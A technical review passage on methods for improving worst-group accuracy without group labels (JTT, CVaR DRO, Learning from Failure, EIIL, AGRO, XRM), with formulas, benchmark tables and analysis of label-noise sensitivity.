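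### The algorithm

JTT adds two settings to those of ordinary training: the length of the first run, $T$, and the repetition factor, $\lambda$.

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Run this network on the training set and collect the examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
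4. Train a new network on this set by ERM.

The second run therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \; + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

which is the ERM objective again if $\lambda = 1$.

The first run has to stop early, because a network that fits every training example leaves the error set empty. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tracked the loss during training on datasets with a strong spurious attribute. The loss soon fell to almost zero on examples where the attribute agreed with the label. On examples where they disagreed, it rose at first and began to fall only after the network had nearly fitted the others. If training stops after the first loss has fallen but before the second has, the network misclassifies mainly the examples where the attribute and label disagree.

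This pattern appears only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label. Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits in which 99% of the images had the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained to predict the digit scored 50.3% on test images with evenly mixed colours, compared with 96.4% when the training colours were also evenly mixed. A network trained to predict the colour scored almost 100% in both cases. JTT should therefore work best on failures caused by an easy shortcut.

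Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT lost its lead over ERM. The chosen first run lasted 60 epochs on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on each text dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for first runs of 40 to 60 epochs and dropped for much shorter or longer ones. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, see this sensitivity as a general weakness of two-stage methods, since a failure in the first stage also harms the second.

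The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 images), about the same as with all of it. With a twentieth, it reached 76.0%. On CelebA, where a twentieth is 993 images, using only that many did not lower worst-group accuracy.

### CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two earlier methods that also train without group labels. CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk, minimizes the loss under the least favourable weighting of the training examples:

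$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1, \;\; 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The cap on $w_i$ forces the weight to spread over at least $\alpha n$ examples. The maximum puts equal weight on the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest loss and none on the rest, so the objective is the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. If every group makes up at least that fraction, no group's average loss can exceed this value. The guarantee covers groups that nobody has identified, but the examples with the highest loss may have little connection to any group. On Waterbirds, the best setting was $\alpha = 0.2$, which puts the weight on 959 images, but bird and background disagree in only 240 images in the whole training set.

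Learning from Failure (LfF), Nam and colleagues' method, trains two networks side by side. It makes one of them rely on the shortcut deliberately, by giving it the generalized cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its gradient, and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 32%. The network therefore concentrates on what it already gets right, which is mostly what the shortcut explains.

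The other network becomes the final classifier. It uses ordinary cross-entropy, but LfF weights each example by

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the example's loss under the biased network and $\ell_D$ its loss under the final one. An example with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with losses of 0.05 and 0.2 gets 0.2. On coloured digits with only 0.5% exceptions, LfF raised accuracy on evenly mixed test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%.

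JTT is simpler than LfF because its first network trains by plain ERM and finishes before the final network starts training. CVaR DRO and LfF both keep changing the example weights while the final model trains.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on the same validation sets. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with JTT's recovered share in the last column.

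| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Recovered share, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

JTT's mean recovered share is 75%, compared with 34% for LfF and 21% for CVaR DRO. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and include their adjustment for group size. JTT's share on Waterbirds would be considerably higher if measured against group DRO without this adjustment.

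The 95% on CivilComments is the least impressive of the four shares. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two classes achieves about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on this dataset. JTT appears to have done something very similar, judging by their figures for the error set. By those figures, the first model misclassified about 96% of the toxic comments in every identity group and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones, so it must have classified nearly everything as non-toxic. The error set made up about 11% of the training data and consisted largely of toxic comments. Repeating each of its comments six times raised its share to 43% of the samples in the second run, which brought the classes close to balance.

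Across the datasets, JTT lowers average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points and group DRO by 2.8. JTT's largest loss is on CelebA, where average accuracy falls from 95.6% to 88.0%. The CelebA error set has roughly 14,000 images, about three quarters of them of blond women. The second run repeats each of these images 50 times, which raises the share of blond people from 15% of the training images to around 70% of the samples. A model trained on this mixture will probably label too many people blond.

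Other teams have obtained similar results on the image datasets. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports 84.6% for JTT on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA, against 68.7% and 48.7% for ERM. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 71.9% for JTT and 76.2% for group DRO, about the same gap between the two methods as on Waterbirds.

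JTT helped much less on FEVER, where a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Claims containing negation words are usually refuted, and the worst group consists of those that are supported. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) reports that JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 48.6% to 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs.

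### How an impure error set can help

Most of the error set does not belong to the worst group. On Waterbirds, where the worst group is waterbirds on land, the error set contains 49 of that group's 56 training images (87.5%). These make up only 19.1% of the error set, which has about 257 of the 4,795 training images. With $\lambda = 100$, those 49 images account for 4,900 of roughly 30,000 samples in the second run, and the worst group's share rises from 1.2% to about 16%.

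The other groups' shares change too. The counts in the table follow from the rates at which Liu and colleagues found each group in the error set.

| Group | Training images | In the error set (approx.) | Share of training set | Share of samples, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3.8% | 23% |
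| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16% |

In the original training set, a model that classifies by background alone is right 95% of the time. On the samples of the second run, it is right about 61% of the time, slightly less often than a model that always answers "waterbird". The background is therefore a much weaker predictor in the second run, even though more than half of the error set consists of birds on their usual background.

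Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that recall matters more than precision here, because giving extra weight to a majority image does little harm, whereas a minority image that is missed has almost no influence. Kumar trained a network to convergence on Waterbirds, blurred the training images and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This flagged 462 images, 63% of them false alarms, and caught 70% of the 240 images in which the bird does not match the background. Balancing the training data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is a single training run on one dataset, and Kumar did not vary precision and recall separately.

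Precision limits what JTT can do, because the worst group's share of the second run cannot exceed its share of the error set, however large $\lambda$ is. The next table compares the four datasets. Its last two columns can be calculated from the others and the size of the worst group.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Recall of worst group | Precision | Error set as share of training data | Worst group's share: training set → second run |
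|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 5% | 1.2% → 16% |
| CelebA | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 9% | 0.9% → 8% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 30% | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| CivilComments | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 11% | 0.9% → 3.4% |

On MultiNLI, the first model misclassifies almost a third of the training set, and the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation word) is only about twice as common among the errors as elsewhere. Repeating the errors hardly changes that group's share of the training data, which may be why JTT recovers least on this dataset.

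### Which examples matter

If JTT works by changing the mixture of groups, it should not matter much which images represent each group. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%.

Changing the mixture had a larger effect. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by six points, to 80.7%, even though these birds appear on their usual background. They suspect that these images help because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. The backgrounds may also matter, because without the extra copies, 87% of the water scenes in the second run would show landbirds, and the model could learn a new shortcut in which water predicts a landbird.

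A comparison using true group labels supports this. Liu and colleagues used those labels to find and upweight all examples where the spurious attribute and the label disagree. This reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT, even though JTT identifies these examples imperfectly. On CelebA, these examples are blond men and non-blond women, and the women outnumber the men roughly fifty to one, so giving both groups the same extra weight does little to improve accuracy on blond men.

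Liu and colleagues also ran replacement tests whose outcome appears at first to contradict the swap result. They divided the Waterbirds images into those where the bird matches its background and those where it doesn't, then replaced error-set images with random ones of the same kind. Replacing the mismatched images lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, and replacing the matched ones lowered it a lot. They take this as a sign that JTT picks particularly informative examples, though they add that a change in class balance could also be responsible.

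The second explanation fits the numbers better. Each half contains both classes, so these replacements change the proportions of the groups. Nearly all of the roughly 140 error-set images where bird and background agree are waterbirds, while 77% of such images in the training set are landbirds. Replacing the 140 at random with such training images would leave only about 30 waterbirds. The earlier swap kept all four groups at their original size and barely reduced performance.

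*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found that the mixture of groups matters most, in experiments that kept a trained network's features and fitted only a new final layer. Worst-group accuracy closely followed the ratio of minority to majority examples in the data used to fit that layer. It was also very similar to the worst-group accuracy of a whole network trained by ERM on data with the same ratio.

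### Recomputing the error set

Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set as the second model trained on Waterbirds, replacing it with that model's current errors at regular intervals and retuning all settings each time. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 72.1% with one every 20. It was 86.8% with an update every 30 epochs and 88.6% with one every 50, no worse than with a fixed set.

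Frequent updates probably fail because the model soon learns the examples with extra weight, so they leave the set at the next update. The model can then start relying on the shortcut again before they return. CVaR DRO, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, shows this kind of instability. On Waterbirds, the share of the worst group that received extra weight fluctuated during training and at times dropped to 20%, whereas JTT's fixed set always covers 87.5% of that group.

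On CelebA, CVaR DRO had a different problem, which was that it left out most of the worst group, blond men. Its best setting of $\alpha$ was the size of the smallest group, so only 1,387 images could receive weight at a time. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of these images than of JTT's error set, but the images included just 13% of all blond men.

### Mislabelled examples

A model can also misclassify an example because the label is wrong. If someone has labeled an ordinary landbird on land as a waterbird, the first network will predict "landbird", and JTT will add the image to the error set and repeat it with the wrong label 100 times. GEORGE could partly guard against such errors by discarding very small clusters, but JTT has no comparable step.

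Oh and colleagues measured the damage from label noise by flipping a random share of the labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, including results for their own method, END, which selects examples differently.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds: ERM | LfF | JTT | END | CelebA: ERM | LfF | JTT | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 71.0% | 84.6% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 78.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
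| 10% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 56.5% | 84.2% | 47.7% | 8.0% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 72.6% | 6.0% | 83.2% | 48.0% | 2.7% | 24.5% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 66.0% | 2.7% | 81.8% | 48.5% | 5.2% | 15.1% | 77.8% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, JTT does worse than ERM on Waterbirds but still beats it by 27 points on CelebA. With 20% wrong, it does far worse than ERM on both. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds is then 13.5%, much worse than guessing, which suggests that the second model learned the wrong labels. This is plausible because flipping 20% of the labels produces 959 wrong ones, and if all of them entered the error set and $\lambda$ stayed at 100, wrong labels would outnumber correct ones about four to one in the second run.

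A developer could avoid the worst of this by retuning. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ERM, so JTT should never do much worse than ERM if it is tuned on a large enough validation set with correct labels. Oh and colleagues followed Liu and colleagues' experimental setup, so the collapse to 2.7% may partly reflect settings that suited clean data.

Making the first model more resistant to label noise does not help. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that a robust model's correct predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so the error set fills with mislabelled majority examples.

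END instead selects the examples on which the first model is least certain, whatever their label. A mislabeled landbird on land has a high loss, but the model is confident about it, so END leaves it out. To get usable estimates of uncertainty, END needs a noise-resistant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and an average over several saved versions of the network. On clean data, it does about as well as JTT.

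Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before they build the error set. They give each example the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a trained network, where the classes usually form tight clusters. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the benefit shrinks when the network that supplies the features was trained on noisy labels, and shrinks further when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. Their own method weights training examples by their similarity to validation examples with true group labels, rather than by errors or losses.

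The flipped labels in these experiments are artificial, but real datasets contain annotation errors too. Chen and colleagues looked for them by identifying outliers, examples whose features lie far from the average of their class. They checked random samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples by hand. On FEVER, 24 of the outliers had a wrong label, compared with 1 of the others. On MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4.

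Chen and colleagues then removed the outliers from JTT's error set, about 2,000 examples on each dataset. This raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3% and made no clear difference on FEVER. Hardly any of the removed MultiNLI examples came from the worst group. Most belonged to the entailment class, so giving these outliers extra weight had apparently reduced accuracy in another class.

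## EIIL and AGRO: groups found by an adversarial search

EIIL and AGRO search for the division of the training data on which a model performs worst, whereas GEORGE and JTT take their groups directly from a first model's features or errors. EIIL looks for two groups between which the relationship of the model's features to the label differs as much as possible. AGRO trains a small network to sort examples into groups so that the classifier's loss on the worst group is high. Each method then trains a new classifier using the groups it found.

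### The invariance principle and the IRM penalty

EIIL builds on invariant learning, which uses training data divided into environments. The spurious attribute's relation to the label differs between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of telling cows from camels. In one country, 80% of the cow photographs might show green pasture, and in another 90%. The link between cows and grass varies but a cow's shape does not, so a classifier should rely on shape.

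The invariance principle turns this into a condition on a model's features $\Phi(x)$. Inputs with the same features should have the same average label $y$ in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h.$$

This is hard to check directly, so invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses a penalty instead. For two classes, let $s(x)$ be the model's raw output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, and let $R_e(s)$ be its average loss in environment $e$. Training minimizes

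$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(s) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w \cdot s)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The multiplier $w$ is fixed at 1, and the derivative shows whether changing $w$ slightly would lower the loss. If it would, the model's predictions in that environment are too confident or not confident enough, and the penalty is positive.

The standard test is to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the recorded label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

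Suppose a model predicts from colour and is 85% confident in every prediction. It is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087. A model that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both environments, because shape is equally reliable in each.

### The search for environments

IRM takes the environments as given and adjusts the model to lower the penalty. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, reversed the roles. Their method, EIIL, keeps a model fixed and adjusts the environments to raise the penalty:

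1. Train a reference model $\tilde{s}$ by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, starting from random values.
3. Change these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximize

$$\sum_{e \in \{1,2\}} \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e) \, \ell(w \cdot \tilde{s}(x_i), y_i) \Big|_{w=1} \right|.$$

4. Assign each example to one environment at random according to its probabilities.
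5. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

The probabilities are "soft" assignments because the search uses gradients, which cannot be taken through a yes-or-no choice. There is only one probability per training example, so the search takes little compute even for a large network. On Waterbirds, the search took 20,000 steps, but it and the reference model together added only 0.4% to the training time of group DRO.

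### Why the best split separates agreement from disagreement

Creager and colleagues prove which split is best for a reference model that relies only on the spurious attribute. For example, the model might use only colour, in a dataset where red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. The share of red images with label 1 is 80% in one of the environments that come with the dataset and 90% in the other, a difference of 0.1. The difference for green images is also 0.1.

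If one environment contains all the images whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest, every red image in the first has label 1 and every red image in the second has label 0. The average label of red images then differs by 1 between the environments, the largest possible difference, and the same is true of green images. To satisfy the invariance principle on this split, a model must ignore colour completely.

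However, this split is not the only optimal one, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge. Putting all images with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other also gives a difference of 1, whatever the reference model has learned.

The penalty in step 3 differs between these two splits. A larger $w$ lowers the loss on every correctly classified example and raises it on every misclassified one. The sum is therefore largest when one environment contains all the correctly classified examples and the other contains all the misclassified ones. With the colour-based model, a split by label puts both kinds of example in each environment, and their derivatives cancel out.

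For two classes, the optimal split separates the reference model's errors from its correct predictions. JTT divides the data the same way, but EIIL passes both parts to IRM or group DRO. Whether the split is useful depends on why the reference model makes its errors, because the data alone generally don't determine the right environments.

### Coloured digits and Waterbirds

For the coloured digits, Creager and colleagues merged the two training environments and used EIIL to infer new ones. The table shows mean accuracy over ten runs.

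| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| GEORGE | 84.6% | 12.8% |
| IRM, given environments | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| IRM, environments inferred by EIIL | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| ERM on images without colour | 75.3% | 72.6% |

EIIL's lead over the given environments is about three points, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.7 points. The lead is small, but the slight difference between the given environments explains it well. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports a test accuracy of 68.0% for EIIL in its own runs. GEORGE fails here because it looks for groups within a class. Learning from Failure reached 90% test accuracy with its default setting, which is more than a classifier can reach using shape alone. Its training accuracy was 15%, so it had learned the colour rule in reverse.

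On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used group DRO in the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 60.3% for ERM, 78.7% for EIIL and 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels, so EIIL closed 76% of the gap between the other two. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. EIIL placed most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same inferred environment.

The result depends indirectly on true group labels because, as with GEORGE, the settings for group DRO came from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with those labels. The reference model trained for a single epoch, and Creager and colleagues report that longer training gave worse results. They suspect that a network relies on the background most heavily early in training, an assumption also behind JTT.

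The EIIL experiment on CivilComments used a simple split into errors and correct predictions instead of the adversarial search, so it does not really test the search. Choosing the reference model by worst-group validation accuracy selected one that gives every comment the same label. Its errors are exactly the comments of the other class, so group DRO received the class labels as groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO with identity labels, but this gain comes from balancing the classes.

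Another experiment separates the effect of the split from that of the penalty. Creager and colleagues trained models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, resampling the data so that the correlation of race and sex with income reverses between the training and test sets. IRM with random environments reached 17.6% test accuracy. Training on the inferred environments with equal weight but no penalty reached 69.2%, and adding the penalty raised this to 79.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the smaller environment more weight. The team chose settings by test accuracy, so these figures are biased upward.

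The IRM penalty is less reliable than the results on coloured digits suggest. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that it can fail on variants of this dataset, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape is not. Creager and colleagues also cite a large comparison in which IRM and similar methods did not consistently beat ERM when all methods were tuned the same way. Using group DRO in the second stage avoids this problem but gives up IRM's aim of learning features that hold in new environments.

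### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits. Colour agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time on average, so a reference model trained with ERM relies mainly on colour when more than about 15% of the labels are wrong, and mainly on shape when fewer are.

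With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the given environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM worked well and EIIL failed because the reference model classified by shape. Its errors were then mostly on mislabelled examples, and a model that is invariant across the split between correct and wrong labels has to ignore shape. With a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference, EIIL worked at every noise level.

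*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) similarly found that ERM relied more on spurious features as the share of wrong labels grew. Label noise can therefore make the reference model more suitable for EIIL, even though it also adds mislabeled examples to that model's errors.

Running EIIL on a model that does not rely on a strong shortcut could make the model worse. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of distribution shift expected in use. The developer therefore needs some idea of the failure beforehand.

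### AGRO's slicing model

EIIL handles two classes and assigns each training example separately. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list of probabilities with a slicing model called the grouper. This small network takes a description of an example and outputs its probability of belonging to each of $m$ groups, so similar examples get similar assignments.

The classifier, with parameters $\theta$, and the grouper, with parameters $\phi$, have opposite objectives:

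$$\min_\theta \; \max_\phi \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \, L_g(\theta, \phi),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$, with each example counted by its probability of belonging to the group. The weights $q_g$ add up to one and have the same kind of cap as in CVaR DRO, applied to whole groups instead of single examples. AGRO's form of group DRO therefore puts the weight on the highest-loss groups that together make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data.

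In practice, AGRO trains the two networks in turn:

1. Train the classifier by ERM for three epochs.
2. Describe each training example by its label, its features from a general pretrained network and from a network trained on the task, and the class probabilities from a model that did not train on that example.
3. Train the grouper to reproduce the clusters of DOMINO, a slice discovery tool that clusters examples by features, label and prediction together.
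4. Freeze the classifier and train the grouper for one to five epochs to raise the loss of the worst groups.
5. Freeze the grouper and train the classifier on its groups with group DRO.

The predictions in step 2 come from cross-validation because a large network makes almost no errors on its own training data. Step 3 keeps the grouper from putting every example in one group, which it does when it starts from random values. With a single group, group DRO is the same as ERM.

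Paranjape and colleagues describe AGRO as joint, end-to-end training, but they ran the adversarial round only once. More rounds brought no further gain, and each extra round requires new features for the whole training set. Switching between the two networks at every minibatch lowered worst-group accuracy. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating updates in EIIL and found no benefit. In both methods, the adversary searches once and the classifier then trains on fixed groups.

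### Results on WILDS

Paranjape and colleagues tested AGRO on the four standard benchmarks, using the versions in the WILDS collection. They measured accuracy on ten groups known to be difficult: two each for MultiNLI and Waterbirds and three each for CelebA and CivilComments. Group DRO received true labels only for the first group in each dataset. The table shows accuracy on that group. The last row gives the mean over all ten groups, calculated from the published figures.

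| Group | ERM | JTT | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO | Group DRO | Recovered share, AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, negation words | 75.8% | 71.9% | 54.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% | 84.2% | 77% |
| Waterbirds on land | 90.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% | 80% |
| CelebA, blond men | 39.6% | 75.8% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 86.8% | 63% |
| CivilComments, toxic, mentions "black" | 58.3% | 40.7% | 52.8% | 88.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% | 102% |
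| Mean of ten groups | 63.6% | 66.5% | 64.2% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 74% |

AGRO's headline claim is an 8% improvement over earlier discovery methods on known worst groups. This figure may come from comparing AGRO with the average of JTT, GEORGE and EIIL, which it beats by 8.3 percentage points. It beats EIIL, the best of the three, by only 1.6 points. The other headline figure, a 25.5% gain over ERM, is the mean relative gain across the ten groups and corresponds to 13.4 percentage points.

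Paranjape and colleagues found EIIL's search too slow for large datasets, so in their comparison with AGRO, the "EIIL" column shows group DRO with the class labels as groups on every WILDS dataset except Waterbirds. This baseline beats AGRO on all three CivilComments groups, by 12 to 18 points. On Waterbirds, where they did run the search, EIIL's score depended heavily on the checkpoint and rose to 97.0% when they used the true worst group to choose the checkpoint.

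AGRO is more consistent. It improved on ERM for nine of the ten groups and lost 1.3 points on the other, landbirds on water. It also helped with a second shortcut in MultiNLI, the assumption that two sentences with the same words have the same meaning. AGRO raised accuracy on the corresponding group from 45.5% to 51.8%, whereas group DRO with true negation labels lowered it to 43.1%.

AGRO's gain on Waterbirds is hard to judge because the pretrained network was already strong. The scores are consistent with a test group of 133 images, so AGRO's lead over ERM is about eight images. A test with a weaker network was more informative. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 52.6% to 78.9%, compared with 81.0% for group DRO.

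The adversarial step seems to matter. When Paranjape and colleagues used the DOMINO slices directly as groups for group DRO, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 77.4%, compared with 90.2% for ERM and 94.7% for AGRO with the same features. On MultiNLI, DOMINO reached 76.8% and AGRO reached 79.2%. A coherent slice with many errors is therefore not always a good group to train on.

AGRO's access to group labels is unclear. The main text calls the method completely unsupervised, and AGRO chooses checkpoints by accuracy on its own inferred groups. But the appendix states that the team tuned $\alpha$ by accuracy on the known worst groups. The final value equals the default of 0.2 on every WILDS dataset except CelebA, so any advantage from this tuning is probably largest on CelebA.

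### Datasets without known groups

Paranjape and colleagues also trained on three datasets without predefined groups. They measured accuracy on other datasets for the same task, where shortcuts from the training data may not hold.

| Training data → test data | ERM | GEORGE | EIIL | AGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) → IMDb | 86.0% | 85.7% | 64.5% | 86.8% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) → PAWS | 38.1% | 30.9% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
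| MS-COCO (seven objects) → SpatialSense | 89.9% | 87.3% | 64.4% | 91.3% |

The gains over ERM were small. Across SST2's test set and six related ones, AGRO's mean relative gain was 0.5%, and on Twitter messages it lost 3.4 points. PAWS contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order, and AGRO still answered fewer than half of them correctly. EIIL did better on PAWS, but its accuracy on QQP itself fell from 91.2% to 82.7%, while AGRO's rose slightly.

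These tests show that AGRO's groups do little harm on a new task, whereas GEORGE and EIIL did more harm in the same experiments. A new dataset differs from the training data in many ways at once, so the tests do not show that AGRO corrected a particular failure.

### Whether people recognize the groups

A group is easier to trust if a person can see what its members have in common. Paranjape and colleagues tested whether people could do this for the five groups with the highest error rates in each of MultiNLI, SST2 and CelebA. They showed graduate students a few examples from one group and two more examples, one from the same group and one from another. The students picked the example from the same group 70.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

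This is weak evidence of coherence, because it rests on 45 judgements, three for each of 15 slices. The students mostly agreed (a Fleiss kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the judgements carry little more information than 15 independent ones would. The slices were also not the groups that AGRO trained on. To keep each slice below 100 examples, the team had the grouper produce many more groups than the 6 to 12 used for training on these datasets.

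Some slices did have a recognizable pattern. In one from MultiNLI, the second sentence contained words such as "all" or "only" and the model predicted "neutral". In another, the examples contained antonyms and the model predicted "contradiction". In CelebA, the model classified blond people with hats, sunglasses or short hair as non-blond. The students also edited the text examples in ways they expected to change the model's prediction, but nobody checked whether the prediction changed.

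### Noise and hard examples

EIIL and AGRO, like GEORGE and JTT, can group mislabeled examples with those from a failing group. Oh and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class problem, wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole.

Wrong labels could severely affect EIIL. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong and the reference model predicted from the background alone, the environment in which label and background disagree would contain about 216 correctly labelled images and 456 wrongly labelled ones. Group DRO would give this environment extra weight even though two-thirds of its labels are wrong.

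EIIL's success on the coloured digits, where a quarter of the labels are wrong, is little evidence about this danger. Each digit's colour was chosen to match its recorded label, even when that label was wrong, so a wrong label is no more likely than a correct one to disagree with the colour. Wrong labels are therefore no more common among the colour-based model's errors than elsewhere. In Waterbirds, the background matches the actual bird, so a wrong label usually disagrees with the background.

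EIIL can assign any single example to either environment, and its only protection against noise is a reference model that fails mainly because of the shortcut. AGRO has somewhat more protection, because its grouper must assign examples by their features and starts from coherent clusters. Paranjape and colleagues also limited the number of groups so that the average group holds more than 5% of the data.

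With 500 groups on CelebA, AGRO produced a slice of photographs of one celebrity with ginger hair whom the dataset labels as blond. The model's predictions on this slice were correct but counted as errors. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell with many groups or a very small $\alpha$, and the AGRO team suspects that noisy examples and outliers were the cause. With too few groups or a large $\alpha$, AGRO behaved like ERM. The right setting probably depends on how noisy the data are, and neither the EIIL team nor the AGRO team measured how wrong labels affect its method on Waterbirds or CelebA.

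Better groups would not fully solve the problem, because the second stage is also vulnerable. Jo and colleagues trained group DRO with true group labels after randomly flipping some class labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 54.8% |

Jo and colleagues conclude that methods that infer groups and then use group DRO share this weakness. These methods include AGRO, and EIIL as Creager and colleagues ran it on Waterbirds.

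Neither method has a remedy for inherently hard examples, and group DRO gives them more weight as long as their loss stays high. AGRO caps the group weights, which limits how much these examples can influence training, but a developer still has to inspect the groups to find out what they contain.

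## XRM: groups found without any group labels, and the limits of inference

JTT and EIIL depend on stopping the first model's training at the right moment, and finding that moment usually requires a validation set with true group labels. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) report that earlier two-stage methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping.

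Cross-risk minimization (XRM) uses no true group labels in training or validation. It trains two networks that reinforce each other's reliance on a shortcut, then groups the data by the networks' mistakes.

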